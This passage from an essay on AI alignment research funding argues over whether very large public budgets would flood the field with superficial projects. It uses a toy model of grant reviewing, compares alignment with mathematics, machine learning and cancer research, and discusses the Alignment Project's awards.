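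### Would large public sums fill the field with empty work?

Some alignment researchers would rather have no public funding at all. They expect that a very large sum, say $100 billion a year, would attract many projects that are about alignment in name only. Politicians can't judge the work, so they would defer to the recognized experts. But the average researcher decides which ideas become respectable in a field, and by then the average researcher would be doing useless work. Researchers like that would set the standards, review the grants and train the newcomers. Opponents of public funding cite psychology before its replication crisis, when many celebrated findings rested on statistical mistakes that most psychologists didn't recognize.

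This prediction, that the field would lose its ability to recognize good work, goes further than Wentworth's argument that researchers drift toward easy problems. In the example of the invented agency, there were at first 10 As and 40 Cs, and the agency funded three As and four Cs. If a much bigger budget attracted 20 As and 160 Cs, the agency would fund six As and 16 Cs with equally good reviewers. The As would be a smaller share of the total, but there would be twice as many of them, so the public might reasonably be pleased.

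The trouble comes in the next round if the agency picks one grant holder at random to decide each application. Grant holders who proposed As judge as well as the old reviewers did. Those who proposed Cs can't tell As from Cs, and approve a tenth of everything. If the mix of applications stays the same, the agency now funds about three As and 16 Cs. It gets no more good work than it did with the small budget, and anyone looking for that work has four times as many empty projects to read through.

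One reply is that this argument applies to large sums from any source. Some people who have talked to private funders of AI safety say these funders also rely on superficial signs of quality, and $160 million from a philanthropy can attract empty work as easily as a government grant can. Opponents of public money answer that private funders in this field have mostly understood the problem well enough to pick useful projects. The Alignment Project complicates that answer because it was a public fund run by people who did alignment research themselves, though it also shows that a public body can lose such people quickly.

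Others point to successful fields that depend on public money. France has many permanent, publicly funded posts for mathematicians and an outstanding record in pure mathematics. Machine learning grew very large with public support and kept making progress. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs, and machine-learning researchers have benchmarks, so bad work is less likely to take over. Cancer research, which the critics consider wasteful, still has clinical trials to show which treatments work. Alignment theorists can check proofs too, but a valid proof may have nothing to do with any real AI system.

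A more practical reply is that a wasteful system can still produce more research than a handful of brilliant people with no money. That seems right for moderate sums. The known theory agendas are so small that a few dozen more competent people could hardly make them less productive. The worst outcome also happens only if the agency lets its grant holders choose the next winners. An agency that keeps choosing reviewers based on the quality of their own research can avoid the second round of the example, as long as it can still recognize good research.

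The Alignment Project did attract many applicants, and the Institute had encouraged people from a wide range of fields to apply. But its known winners don't look much like C. The harder cases are competent projects whose connection to alignment is uncertain. For example, the Stanford team with the new training method will test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, which would be useful to any AI developer. It will also examine whether the method's predictability can help steer a model toward aligned behavior. If it can't, the grant will have funded a general improvement in AI training.
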